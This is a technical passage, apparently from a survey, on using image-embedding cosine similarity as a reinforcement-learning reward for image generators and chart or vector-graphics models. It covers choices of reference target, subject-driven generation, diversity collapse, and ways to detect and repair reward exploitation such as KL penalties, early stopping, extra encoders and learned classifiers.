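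The angle between image embeddings is most useful for content such as icons and illustrations, where the meaning depends on shapes and their rough arrangement. It is least useful where the meaning depends on text or exact positions. Tables are the clearest example, since the DINO reward made Qwen3-VL-8B much worse at tables while improving its charts. Charts fall in between because an encoder can compare their shapes, but a reader also needs the labels and bar heights to be right. Much of the measured gain on charts came from the model producing code that runs.

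The evidence about starting models is weaker than the evidence about content because the vector-graphics experiments also differ in their encoders, training methods and test images. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on Liu and colleagues' DINO reward for vector graphics would be a cleaner test. Qwen3-VL-8B scores only 64.2 on the benchmark where VinciCoder-8B-SFT fell from 87.9 to 86.3.

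## Rewarding image generators

A chart reward has one correct answer, and an output is better the closer it comes to it, but a request to an image generator usually has many correct answers. Someone who asks for a dog on a beach would accept thousands of different pictures, and someone who supplies a photograph of their own dog doesn't want the same photograph back. An embedding reward still needs a target, and the choice of target determines which differences between pictures lower the reward.

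Image generators can learn from such a score by reinforcement learning, although they don't write tokens. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as a decision. The sampler adds random noise at every step, so the next image is a random draw around the network's prediction, and a program can compute how probable that draw was. The reward function scores the finished picture, and training makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more probable. Many newer generators denoise without randomness, so Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for these models, adds noise to their steps to make the same calculation possible.

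### What each target leaves free

| Target | What the score leaves free | Shortcuts it invites |
|---|---|---|
| One reference image | Properties to which the encoder is invariant | Copying the reference, including its pose and background |
| Several reference images | The choice among them, if only the best match counts | Repeating one reference, or blending them if the program averages the cosines |
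| A text prompt | Everything the prompt doesn't mention | Writing the prompt into the picture, or adding objects and styles that go with its words |

If the program averages the cosines over a set of references, the output's embedding still has only one best direction. With eight references, the average cosine equals the dot product between the output's embedding, scaled to length one, and the average of the eight reference embeddings, each scaled to length one. Suppose every two references have a cosine of 0.6. An exact copy of one of them then has an average cosine of 0.65, while an embedding that points along the average of all eight gets 0.81. The reward therefore favours a blend of the references over a copy of any one of them, if the generator can produce such a blend.

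If the reward counts only the reference closest to the generated image, the model has no reason to blend the references, because a copy of any one of them scores 1. But a model that copies the same reference every time also scores 1.

A prompt reward may also fail to constrain some things that the prompt does mention, such as which object has which colour, because CLIP's image-text cosine hardly reflects these pairings.

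### A fixed cosine against a trained classifier

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), a text-to-image model, using eight reference images per prompt, which they generated with another model, Qwen-Image. SD3 generated 16 images per prompt, and they computed the reward from DINOv2 features.

One version of the reward, used with Flow-GRPO, was the plain DINO similarity. The other, which Mao and colleagues propose, was a small classifier on top of DINOv2. The classifier learned to score reference images high and SD3's images low, while DINOv2 stayed fixed. It scored the CLS token and a random selection of patch tokens, weighted 0.7 and 0.3 in the final reward. The classifier trained for ten steps for every step of the generator, so it could adapt to changes in SD3's output.

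Twelve expert evaluators compared pairs of pictures on quality, aesthetics and fit to the prompt. They preferred the model trained with the classifier to the one trained on plain DINO similarity in 66.3% of comparisons on quality and 75.2% on aesthetics. They preferred the classifier-trained model to the untrained SD3 in 72.4% of comparisons on aesthetics.

The number of judgements behind these percentages is unclear. The main text of *The Image as Its Own Reward* gives 12,000, which fits 12 people each judging 100 prompts for ten pairs of models. The supplement describes 100 questions with three annotators each, or 300 annotations. No whole number of votes out of 300 rounds to 75.2%, so the larger count seems more likely, unless the researchers dropped some votes. If each comparison covered 100 prompts and each prompt counts as one independent observation, the margin of error on 66.3% is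 about nine percentage points, so the preference for the classifier is unlikely to be chance.

The classifier may have done better because, like a linear probe, it can give extra weight to the coordinates that separate the references from SD3's pictures. But it also differed from the other reward in that it kept learning during training, used patch tokens, and did not compare a picture with any particular reference. Testing a classifier that is trained once and then frozen would help separate the effect of the weighting from the effect of the updates.

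Training with the classifier raised the average DINO similarity between SD3's pictures and the references from 0.592 to 0.621, a change in angle from 53.7 to 51.6 degrees. People clearly noticed the improvement even though the angle changed by only about two degrees, so the classifier did not work mainly by bringing each picture closer to its references. The result was about the same with 200, 500 or 1,000 reference images.

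The share of requested text that a program could read in the pictures also rose, from 0.59 to 0.69, and the score on GenEval, a test of whether the right objects appear, rose from 0.61 to 0.69. Both improved even though the classifier never receives the prompt, possibly because garbled letters and missing objects help it tell SD3's pictures from Qwen-Image's, so SD3 earns more reward by avoiding them. Imitation alone doesn't explain the gain in appearance, since ordinary fine-tuning lost to the classifier reward in over 70% of comparisons on quality and on aesthetics.

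### Did the plain similarity reward make pictures worse?

The plain reward did worse than the classifier, but that does not mean it damaged SD3. *GARDO* (2025) defines reward hacking as a model doing worse than its starting model on the true reward after maximising the proxy. To show that here, evaluators would have to compare SD3 trained on plain DINO similarity with the original SD3. Mao and colleagues report this comparison for other rewards but not for this one. The supplement shows sample pictures from the two models side by side, without ratings.

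The untrained SD3 and the model trained on plain similarity can be roughly compared through the classifier-trained model, which was tested against both. On aesthetics, the classifier-trained model won at odds of about 2.6 to 1 against the untrained SD3 and 3.0 to 1 against the plain-similarity model. If these odds combine as they do in chess ratings, the plain-similarity model would beat the untrained SD3 in about 46% of comparisons. With 100 independent prompts per comparison, the uncertainty range is roughly 32% to 62%, so the plain reward may have hurt aesthetics, helped somewhat or made little difference.

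In the same study, a plain cosine did seem to help as a second reward term. When Flow-GRPO rewarded SD3 only for legible text, accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91, but the pictures became less attractive. Mao and colleagues then added the CLIP cosine between each picture and a reference image. Accuracy was again 0.91, and evaluators preferred the new pictures on aesthetics in 85.3% of comparisons with pictures from the text-only reward, though aesthetics remained slightly worse than in SD3 before Flow-GRPO training. The cosine can be useful here without ranking excellent pictures correctly, as long as it lowers the reward when the lettering improves at the expense of the rest of the picture.

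### The same dog in a new scene

In subject-driven generation, the user supplies a picture of a particular dog, person or object and a prompt that places it somewhere else. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) describes the requirement that the subject stay recognisable even when its pose, expression, viewpoint and surroundings change a great deal.

The cosine with the reference image doesn't separate preserving the subject from following the prompt. Suppose the reference photograph shows a dog sitting on a sofa and the prompt asks for the same dog swimming in a lake. A copy of the photograph has a cosine of 1, while a correct picture has a lower one because the background, the pose and the visible parts of the dog have changed. Masking out the background removes its effect, but the reward still favours the sitting pose.

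In *From Competition to Synergy*, Huang, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained UNO, a subject-driven generator, on DINOv2 similarity for identity and HPS-v3, a model of human preferences, for following the prompt. With equal weights, identity improved but prompt-following collapsed. Raising the weight of the prompt reward to 1.5 prevented the collapse, but the model then learned identity poorly. These are only two settings, so a ratio between them might have worked better.

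Part of the difficulty is that a weighted sum can treat a copy like a mediocre picture. If a copy has an identity advantage of +1.5 and a prompt advantage of −1.5, the sum is 0, the same as for a picture that is average on both. Huang and colleagues add a term based on the product of the two advantages:

S = tanh(identity advantage × prompt advantage)

The program adds a multiple of S to the sum if at least one advantage is positive, and otherwise subtracts it. With a multiple of 1, the copy falls from 0 to −0.98, while a picture with both advantages at +0.5 rises from 1.00 to 1.24. The method also changes the weights during denoising, emphasising the prompt in the early steps, which settle the layout, and identity in the later ones, which add detail. The paper reports that the full method improves both scores over the fixed weights.

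The choice of training prompt can also reduce the conflict. In *Single Image Iterative Subject-driven Generation and Editing*, Shpitzer, Chechik and Schwartz (2025) train a small set of weights added to the generator, using the gradients of two similarity scores computed on a finished picture. One score uses DINO and the other uses IR, a second encoder for recognising objects. They train with a simple prompt such as "image of a dog" and ask for a detailed scene only afterwards.

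| Version | DINO similarity | IR similarity | Similarity to the prompt (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Trained without the simple prompt | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Trained without the DINO score | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Trained without the IR score | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Without the simple prompt, the pictures match the reference better but follow the prompt less closely. When a prompt describes a scene, optimisation can raise the similarity by dropping part of it. This can't happen with "image of a dog", which doesn't describe a scene. The higher DINO score in that row is therefore not clearly an improvement.

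This method sends a gradient through an encoder to a finished picture, as did the set-up that turned directly optimised pixels into noise, but here a generator has to draw the picture, and the program or the user can stop early. The method's FID was 149, compared with 164 and 167 for two other methods that learn from one image, so its outputs did not become noise. Shpitzer and colleagues say that two scores reduce the risk of collapse to one kind of picture, but the table doesn't measure variety, so it can't confirm this.

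### Separating identity from pose in DivRL

In *DivRL*, Wang and colleagues give separate rewards for keeping a subject's identity and for changing its pose. They trained FLUX.1 Kontext with features from a network designed to separate what an object is from what it looks like. Their identity score, VSM, matches positions in the output to positions in the reference that show the same part, such as an ear. The score is the share of matched positions that also look alike. A match can be anywhere in the picture, so the subject can move.

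Their structural score, nSSM, compares the layout of the reference and output pictures. Each picture gets a table of the cosines between every pair of positions, and the score is 1 minus the correlation between the two tables.

For example, the reference might be a row of four patches, A A B B, where different letters stand for features at right angles. A different subject in the same arrangement, C C D D, has the same similarity table, so its nSSM is 0. Rearranging the original subject as A B B A gives an nSSM of 1, but so does C D D C, because the table records only which positions are alike. A model can therefore raise nSSM by drawing the wrong dog in a new pose, and Wang and colleagues saw inconsistent subjects appear when they trained on nSSM alone.

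They therefore trained in two stages of 3,200 steps. The first used only nSSM. The second used:

reward = nSSM, if VSM is at least 0.5

reward = nSSM − 5 × (0.5 − VSM)², if VSM is below 0.5

An output with a VSM of 0.3 loses 0.2 from its reward. Above 0.5, a closer likeness adds no reward, so a copy of the photograph has no advantage over a recognisable dog in a new pose. In a weighted sum, a closer likeness would always add reward. None of the weighted sums that Wang and colleagues tried improved both the share of outputs that kept the subject's identity and the structural diversity of those outputs.

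| Training reward | DINO cosine | VSM | Change of structure (nSSM on DINOv2 features) | Overlap of outlines (lower means more change) | Similarity to the prompt (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1 Kontext) | 0.594 | 0.605 | 0.433 | 0.694 | 0.283 |
| VSM only | 0.670 | 0.688 | 0.383 | 0.757 | 0.278 |
| nSSM only | 0.520 | 0.562 | 0.489 | 0.634 | 0.287 |
| Both, in two stages | 0.600 | 0.614 | 0.453 | 0.694 | 0.279 |

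Rewarding identity alone made the outputs resemble the reference more in structure and outline. Example pictures show the same poses and viewpoints as the reference, and some even keep its style when the prompt asks for another. This happened even though the reward, VSM, was designed to tolerate changes of pose by allowing matches anywhere in the picture. Rewarding the cosine between whole-image embeddings should encourage copying at least as much, although Wang and colleagues did not train on that cosine alone.

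The DINO cosine rose with VSM, from 0.594 to 0.670, but this isn't independent evidence that the dog became easier to recognise. The cosine compares full images, so copying the pose and background also raises it. Judging the first two models by DINO alone would favour the one that copies more.

The two-stage method gives a better balance, but the gain over the original model is small. Structural change rose from 0.433 to 0.453, the overlap of outlines stayed the same, and similarity to the prompt fell slightly. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 should protect identity more strongly, but VSM fell from 0.614 to 0.570. This variation makes it hard to attribute a difference of 0.02 to the method.

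Wang and colleagues repeated the two stages with DINOv2 features and a DINOv2 cosine in place of VSM. Structural change was 0.455 and the DINO cosine was 0.595, almost the same as with VSM. Apparently, a cosine can still work as a minimum requirement even if maximising it in training encourages copying.

### Learning the embedding from one user's choices

A fixed encoder has no information about which differences matter to a particular user. *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method for Stable Diffusion 1.5, trains the embedding on that user's feedback. In each round, the model generates 64 or 128 pictures, and a person marks each as good or bad and picks the best one. A small network then learns an embedding in which good pictures lie closer to the best one than bad pictures do. The reward is a picture's cosine similarity to the best one in this embedding.

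If the similarity in the published loss formula is a cosine, as the text states, then the signs are reversed and the loss would push good pictures away from the best one. The formula makes sense if that quantity is a distance.

Hiranaka and colleagues compared several rewards on the prompt "narcissus by a quiet spring and its reflection in the water", for which the original model often draws something other than the flower.

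| Reward | Share of successful pictures |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.40 |
| Similarity in the generator's own image space, without a learned embedding | 0.76 |
| 1 for good pictures, 0 for bad ones | 0.78 |
| Learned embedding, similarity to the average good picture | 0.82 |
| Learned embedding, similarity to the best picture | 0.91 |

The fairest test of the learned embedding compares 0.82 with 0.76, because both rewards use the average of the good pictures as the target. Using the best picture as the target instead added another nine percentage points. The cosine reward also did better than the good-or-bad labels used to train the embedding, probably because it ranks pictures within each group.

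This took 512 judgements. On a harder task, drawing a normal hand, HERO reached a success rate of 34.2% with 1,152 judgements, about the same as an earlier method reached with 5,000. Each figure measures success on one prompt, according to one person's taste. For the four prompts in the main comparison, the people who gave the feedback also judged the results. Using a longer prompt sometimes worked nearly as well as HERO. For mountains seen from a train window, one written by GPT-4 raised success from 41% to 94%, compared with 99.5% for HERO.

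Retraining the embedding in each round also makes it harder for the generator to exploit an old error, because the user can mark the resulting pictures as bad. HERO resembles Mao and colleagues' classifier in this respect, but it relies on a person instead of a reference set to identify the good pictures.

### CLIP similarity to the prompt

With no reference image, the most direct embedding reward is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the generated image and the prompt. *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (2025) maximises this reward for Stable Diffusion 1.5 by searching over the random noise used during denoising, without changing the model's weights. The best search method raised the reward by 20% over ordinary sampling.

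A 20% rise would be large for this score. It would take 0.28 to 0.336, while the nine systems in Wang and colleagues' comparison, which uses a different set of prompts, range from 0.209 to 0.301. But the search selected the pictures by CLIP score, so the higher score can't establish that people would find them closer to the prompt. It shows only that an unchanged generator can produce pictures that score much higher.

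*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) applies a threshold to the same cosine. It rewards rewritten prompts only if the CLIP cosine between their pictures and the original prompt exceeds the threshold. Raising the cosine further doesn't increase the reward, which removes the incentive to exploit CLIP beyond that point, though a picture with the prompt written across it could still exceed the threshold. In a second version, the reward also includes the cosine itself and a prediction of visual appeal, so the incentive returns.

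Preference models such as PickScore and HPS also start from CLIP, but further training on people's choices between pictures changes what they measure, so results with these models are not evidence about the plain cosine. When Mao and colleagues trained SD3 on PickScore with Flow-GRPO, the score rose from 21.70 to 22.82, but evaluators found the image quality worse. This shows that SD3 could exploit PickScore, but a run on the plain CLIP cosine might fail in a different way.

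In Black and colleagues' prompt reward, a multimodal model describes the picture in words, and a language measure compares the description with the prompt. The reward contains no CLIP cosine between picture and prompt. Training with it made the pictures follow the prompts better, but it also made nearly all of them more cartoon-like, even though nobody had requested that style.

Their aesthetic reward comes closer to an angle. It is a linear function of the CLIP image embedding, fitted to 176,000 human ratings. If u is an embedding of length one, w the fitted weights and b a constant, then:

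score = w · u + b = |w| cos(w, u) + b

Under that condition, maximising the score means turning every picture's embedding towards the same fixed direction, whatever the prompt. The highest-rated pictures were mostly artworks, and after training, a model that had drawn natural-looking animals drew stylised art instead. Training on the angle to a fixed target can therefore change the style of every output, even when the prompts don't mention style.

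### Why the samples become alike

Every reward described so far scores each picture on its own, so the average reward is the same whether a model draws 16 different pictures that each score 0.90 or draws one picture with that score 16 times.

In practice, the scores are rarely equal, and small differences are enough to favour repetition. Suppose a generator draws a dog in two poses equally often, and the poses score 0.90 and 0.89. The model can raise its average score from 0.895 to 0.90 by never drawing the second pose. If a GRPO group contains equal numbers of each pose, standardising the scores turns this gap of 0.01 into advantages of +1 and −1. Real scores also vary within each pose, which shrinks the average difference in advantage between the poses. This slows the loss of the second pose but doesn't reverse it.

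*DiverseGRPO* (2025) found that trained image generators produced similar images, with nearly identical faces and viewpoints in its examples, and attributes the problem to this kind of scoring. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) also lists loss of variety as one of the most serious effects of reward hacking in diffusion models. The vector drawings in Chen and colleagues' experiments also mostly became less varied when the reward included DINOv2 cosine similarity to one reference image.

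Loss of variety and a poor match with the prompt are separate faults. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) calls them diversity collapse and semantic collapse and measures them separately. For diversity, it averages the distance between every pair of images, once with LPIPS and once with the cosine distance between DreamSim features. Scoring each image on its own would miss diversity collapse, because 16 identical images of the right dog would all match the prompt.

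DivRL's structural score has the same limitation, because it compares each output with the reference and not with the other outputs. A model that always drew the dog in the same new pose could score well. Wang and colleagues' example pictures show several poses for one prompt, but the numbers in their table measure only how far the outputs depart from the reference.

Repetition can also have causes other than a similarity reward. DreamBooth learns a subject by fine-tuning on its photographs, without such a reward. When Shpitzer and colleagues gave it a single photograph, using SDXL-Turbo as the generator, its outputs varied less than those of their own method, which does maximise similarity. The average squared pixel difference between outputs was 0.05 for DreamBooth and 0.11 for their method. HERO can lose variety because it starts half of each new batch close to the noise that produced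 the best picture. In a test with a black cat in a box, starting every picture there did not improve the success rate, which was 71%, compared with 75% for the usual half.

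## Detecting an exploited reward and repairing it

A model trained on an embedding score can develop three faults, and each needs a different repair. Blindness means that the score barely changes when an error appears, such as a wrong axis label on a chart. Exploitation means that training finds outputs, such as a picture with the prompt written across it, that score higher than better ones because of a quirk in the encoder or the scoring code. Lost diversity means that the outputs have become nearly identical, though each may be good individually.

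A developer can find blindness before training by introducing errors on purpose. The other two faults usually appear only after training has changed the model's outputs, so the developer has to look for them during the run.

### Signs to watch for

A reward that keeps rising while a separate measure stalls or gets worse is a strong warning of exploitation. On RLRF's icons, the DINO score rose while the pixel error got worse. The separate measure can be as simple as average brightness, which takes almost no computation and which few users want to rise steadily. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tracked brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness while training image generators on a model of human preferences. When that reward was weighted strongly, the pictures became noticeably brighter and whiter. A separate measure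 loses its value once it becomes part of the reward, and it is weak evidence if it uses the same encoder as the reward.

A second encoder can serve as such a measure. In another experiment, Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained an ImageNet generator on a reward built from one encoder's features. They then used four encoders to measure the Fréchet distance between generated and real images (lower is better).

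| Encoder behind the reward | Distance measured with DINOv2 | Distance measured with DINOv3 | Distance measured with SigLIP | Distance measured with Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 159 | 63.7 | 31.2 | 6.43 |
| DINOv2 | 58.3 | 29.4 | 14.3 | 2.14 |
| DINOv3 | 63.2 | 18.5 | 16.5 | 3.02 |
| SigLIP | 87.1 | 38.8 | 16.1 | 2.34 |
| Inception-V3 | 151 | 62.0 | 29.9 | 5.68 |

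Every version improved on all four encoders. With the reward built on DINOv3, the distance fell by 71% when measured with DINOv3 and by 47% when measured with SigLIP. A larger gain on the reward's own encoder is expected, but if the results improved on that encoder and got worse on the others, that would be a reason to stop the run. Improvement on every encoder doesn't rule out a fault, because two encoders can be insensitive to the same misplaced bubble.

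To detect lost diversity, a program can average the cosine between every pair of pictures drawn for one prompt and compare this average with the starting model's. It should use a different encoder from the reward, since the reward's encoder may be invariant to the property that has stopped varying. A higher average indicates lost diversity only in tasks with many acceptable answers, because attempts at a single chart, for example, should become more alike as the model improves.

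When generated images earn a higher average reward than good reference images, Mao and colleagues treat this as a sign of possible reward hacking and retrain the reward model. They also observe that existing preference models give many high-quality reference images low scores, so generated images can score higher because the reward undervalues the references. Scoring the references and the untrained model's outputs before training would reveal this problem.

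A flat reward curve is much harder to interpret. It can occur without any hacking, because the cosine may have little room left to rise, the learning rate may be too low, or every attempt in a group may score the same, which makes all the advantages zero. The model can also get worse while the curve stays nearly flat. In the invented chart test, a correct chart with thicker lines scored 0.993 and a chart with a wrong axis label scored 0.996. If half of the model's attempts switched from the first kind of chart to the second, the average score would rise by only 0.0015.

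### Comparing the references with one another

Mao and colleagues' comparison needs a change to work with angles, because a reference compared with itself has a cosine of 1, which no generated picture can exceed. With several references, a developer can compare each one with the others and use those cosines as the standard. This rule is an inference from Mao and colleagues' signal, not a published result.

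Suppose a user supplies five photographs of one dog, and the reward is the average cosine similarity with all five. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Pictures | Average cosine with the references | Highest cosine with any one reference |
|---|---|---|
| Each photograph against the other four | 0.70 (from 0.66 to 0.74) | 0.80 |
| Generated, before training | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Generated, after 200 steps | 0.66 | 0.74 |
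| Generated, after 600 steps, run A | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Generated, after 600 steps, run B | 0.84 | 0.87 |

After 200 steps, the generated pictures are slightly less similar to the photographs than the photographs are to one another, which is plausible for new pictures of the same dog. After 600 steps, both runs have passed 0.70, so their pictures resemble the photographs more than another real photograph of the dog typically would. The last column shows that run A is nearly copying one photograph. Run B has no almost exact match, but its average similarity is higher than any copy could achieve, which suggests a blend of all five photographs or a pattern that exploits the encoder.

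The developer should stop and inspect the pictures when the average passes the reference-to-reference level, but passing it doesn't prove a fault. If the five photographs show very different places and poses, their cosines with one another will be low, and a good picture with an ordinary background could score higher. The rule can also miss a fault, because a picture of the wrong dog or a set of 16 identical pictures may stay below 0.70.

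The rule doesn't apply to chart reproduction, which has a single reference and rewards an exact copy.

### KL penalties and early stopping

The usual first response to hacking is to keep the model closer to its starting point with a KL penalty. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that this mostly delays the problem. The reward grew more slowly with the penalty, but runs with and without it looked similarly hacked once they reached about the same reward. This comparison was made by eye, without measurements, and the rewards included preference models and rule-based checks. Still, one would expect this result from a penalty that doesn't distinguish hacking from progress.

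Mao and colleagues' results with Stable Diffusion 3 show the downside. Each column gives the score after training on that reward, except the fourth row, which describes training on both rewards together.

| Training | PickScore, a model of human preferences | Accuracy of text in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.70 | 0.58 |
| Flow-GRPO | 22.82 | 0.91 |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 21.84 | 0.80 |
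| Flow-GRPO on both rewards | 21.60 | 0.91 |
| Mao and colleagues' method | 22.78 | 0.91 |

The second row appears to be Flow-GRPO without the penalty. If so, the run with the penalty achieved only an eighth of the gain in PickScore and two thirds of the gain in text accuracy. Mao and colleagues say the penalty also made the pictures look worse, and that a large coefficient blocks learning while a small one fails to prevent hacking. But they report no human ratings for the run with the penalty and don't compare the runs at equal reward. Their figures therefore show how much the penalty slowed training, but little about whether it made the remaining gain more genuine.

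Early stopping also limits how far the model moves. The developer saves the model at intervals and keeps the version that does best on a measure outside the reward. Suppose the cosine rises from 0.95 to 0.97 and then to 0.99, while the share of charts with correct labels rises from 70% to 78% and then falls to 74%. The developer would keep the second version, even though the third has the highest reward. This method needs no penalty during training but depends on a reliable outside measure. The more saved versions the developer compares, the more likely it is that the chosen one did best partly because of errors in that measure.

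Both methods limit exploitation and can preserve some of the starting model's variety, but neither helps with the encoder's blindness to some details. If the encoder hardly responds to axis labels, for example, the model receives no useful signal about them.

### More than one measure

Adding other measures to the reward can help detect errors that angular distance misses. For example, a text check catches a wrong label, and a pixel comparison catches a shifted line. Combining measures can also make the reward harder to exploit, because a trick that raises one score may lower another.

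Liang and colleagues observed this with GenEval, which tests whether the requested objects appear. A model trained on GenEval alone often drew the right objects but simplified or dropped the background. Adding HPS, a model of human preferences, brought back richer scenes. They conclude that a second reward delays hacking and makes it milder, but that shortcuts can still dominate in a long training run, so early stopping remains necessary.

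They also measured what combining rewards costs. The table shows Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 300 training iterations with their method.

| Training | CLIP similarity to the prompt | HPS | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2275 | 0.1750 | 0.2013 |
| On that column's score alone | 0.3029 | 0.3642 | 0.9758 |
| On all three scores together | 0.2772 | 0.3130 | 0.9241 |

Joint training achieved 93% of the gain in GenEval, 73% in HPS and 66% in CLIP similarity. Some of the shortfall may come from slower learning, because the joint run also divided its prompts among three datasets.

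Adding a second reward term doesn't necessarily keep the quantity it measures from getting worse. When Mao and colleagues trained on PickScore and text accuracy together, text accuracy reached 0.91, but PickScore ended slightly below the untrained model's. They attribute such problems to the difficulty of balancing rewards that differ in sensitivity. Developers should therefore plot each term separately, because the total reward can rise while one term falls.

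Using several encoders is a special case of this repair. The earlier experiments with metamers suggest it should help against noise-like exploits, because pictures that matched a photograph for one network often failed to match it for others. It should help less with blindness, because two encoders that shrink a chart to 224 pixels before processing it will lose the same thin lines.

How a program combines the scores also matters. Suppose a picture that exploits DINOv2 has a standardised DINOv2 score of +1.5 and a CLIP score of −0.9, while a good picture has +0.2 and +0.3. If the reward is the average of the two scores, the exploit gets the higher reward, 0.30 compared with 0.25. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the good picture gets the higher reward, 0.2 compared with −0.9. However, using the lower score means a good picture can get a low reward because one encoder is unreliable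 for it.

There is little direct evidence on whether combining encoders makes a reward harder to exploit. Rodriguez and colleagues used a DreamSim reward, which combines several encoders, and Chen and colleagues added DINOv2 to SigLIP, but neither group tested this. Liang and colleagues combined preference, rule-based and text-image scores, so their result doesn't settle the question either.

### A readout trained on ranked examples

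Sometimes the encoder's features contain information about the error, but the angle hardly responds to it. A small trained network, called a readout, can then give more weight to the relevant features while the encoder stays fixed. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) built such a readout to judge how close a robot is to completing a task.

The readout receives two camera images and a sentence describing the goal. For each image, DINOv3 produces 1,024 patch tokens of 384 numbers each. The readout uses these tokens but not the CLS token. It reduces each patch token to four numbers and joins the results in order, which preserves the tokens' positions. It then computes a single score, using the goal sentence to adjust its calculations.

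Training uses pairs of moments from the same task for which the correct reward is known. For each pair, the loss is:

L = log(1 + exp(−(score of the better moment − score of the worse moment) / 2))

The loss is 0.31 if the better moment scores 2 points higher and 1.31 if it scores 2 points lower. The readout therefore learns to rank moments correctly without having to reproduce the exact rewards.

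On new recordings of its training tasks, the readout ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by between 6% and 70% of the full range. Its accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51 on a task it hadn't trained on, closing a drawer instead of opening one. Part of this drop comes from the test itself, because the true reward for closing the drawer is almost always zero during random movement, which leaves little to rank. On recordings of a skilled robot, the rank correlation fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72.

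The charts deliberately altered for the test before training could provide the ranked pairs. A chart with a bar 5% too tall should rank above one with the bar 20% too tall, and a correct chart in another font should rank above both. The readout would need the patch tokens of both the original chart and the attempt. This extrapolates from robot pictures to charts, and Krack and colleagues didn't test it.

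Such a readout can detect errors that the angle misses, but only if the encoder represents them. If the patch tokens contain no trace of an extra zero in an axis label, no weighting of them will reveal it. Most of the work is collecting ranked examples for each kind of error. The readout can also fail on outputs unlike its training examples, and reinforcement learning tends to produce such outputs.

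Krack and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping a separate signal for success and using the readout only to reward progress. A move that raises the predicted score from 0.2 to 0.6 adds 0.4 to the reward, and the reverse move subtracts 0.4, apart from a small discount for later rewards, so the robot can't accumulate reward by going back and forth. In theory, this form of reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, but the guarantee requires the full state of the scene, and a camera image may not show all of it. A model that writes a whole chart program before receiving one score has no intermediate moves to reward, so it wouldn't get this protection.

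### A classifier trained on real and generated pictures

A readout can also learn without rankings. In Beltran-Velez and colleagues' method, discriminator-guided reinforcement learning, a linear classifier on frozen DINOv2 features learns to tell real images from those of the starting generator. Its output then becomes the reward. With a perfect classifier, the reward for a picture x would be:

reward(x) = log(probability of x among real images / probability of x from the starting generator)

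This reward makes the KL penalty more useful. The optimum for the reward and penalty together multiplies each picture's starting probability by exp(λ × reward), where λ is the weight of the reward relative to the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the starting generator draws dogs sitting 80% of the time and running 20% of the time, while real photographs are split evenly. The rewards are log(0.5/0.8) for sitting and log(0.5/0.2) for running. At λ = 1, both probabilities become 0.5, matching the photographs. At λ = 10, fewer than one picture in 100,000 would show a sitting dog.

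In the experiments, weights of 5 to 10 gave the best results, probably because training stopped well short of the optimum and the classifier was imperfect. At a weight of 20, the pictures covered less of the variety in the real images, and by 40 the model had collapsed. It also collapsed at a weight of 10 without a penalty that discourages the classifier from responding sharply to small pixel changes. Limits like these matter because training sends the reward's gradient through DINOv2 to the finished picture, and optimising pixels directly by the same route produced noise.

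With a suitable weight, the method reduced one ImageNet generator's FID from 9.38 to 2.62 when sampling without guidance. The gains were smaller with guidance, and FID got slightly worse for two of the four generators tested. Pictures from all four generators scored higher than before on four preference models that were not used in training. Fine-tuning took 3,000 steps, compared with more than a million for the original training.

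Beltran-Velez and colleagues keep the classifier fixed while the generator trains, to avoid the instability that occurs when the two train against each other, as in GANs. Mao and colleagues keep updating their classifier, so it can learn to reject a new exploit after the generator finds it. These experiments don't directly compare fixed and updated classifiers.

A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a reward. Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained a classifier from scratch that identified generated images with 95% accuracy, but using it as the reward produced the worst generator in their comparison. They suspect that such classifiers rely on artefacts unrelated to image quality. Frozen features reduce this risk by limiting which differences the classifier can use.

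That limit also means that the generator doesn't change where DINOv2 records no difference between real and generated pictures. The method can reduce exploitation, and at a moderate weight it can restore variety that the starting generator lacks. But the result depends heavily on the choice of reference pictures. When Mao and colleagues used anime or science-fiction pictures, Stable Diffusion 3's output took on those styles. A classifier that takes only one picture at a time also can't check whether a generated dog is the user's dog.

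### Rewards on whole sets of pictures

Lost diversity is a property of a set of pictures, so the most direct repair is to score whole sets. The Fréchet distance does this by comparing the average and spread of the generated set with those of the real set. For a single feature, it equals the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose real pictures have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator that always draws the same picture, at the average, has a distance of 1. A generator with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.9 has a distance of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The second generator is far better by this measure, but a reward for closeness to the average picture would score the first one higher.

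It is hard to tell which images deserve credit for a set's score. In *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) start with a large set of generated images, replace 1% of it with new images of the same categories, and recompute the FID. The new images all receive the negative FID as their reward. Comparing many replacements shows which groups of images improve the set. The researchers regenerate the full set from time to time because the model changes during training.

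They compared this set reward with ImageReward, a preference model that scores each picture separately. The original ImageNet generator had an FID of 8.30. Training on ImageReward raised the FID to 34.26, and the example pictures lost variety and acquired strange rainbow patterns. Training on the set reward lowered the FID by 30%, to 5.77. That drop is partly expected because FID was the reward, but the Fréchet distance computed with DINOv2 also fell by 28%, from 230 to 165. Because ImageReward is a preference model, its result doesn't establish how much variety a plain cosine reward would destroy.

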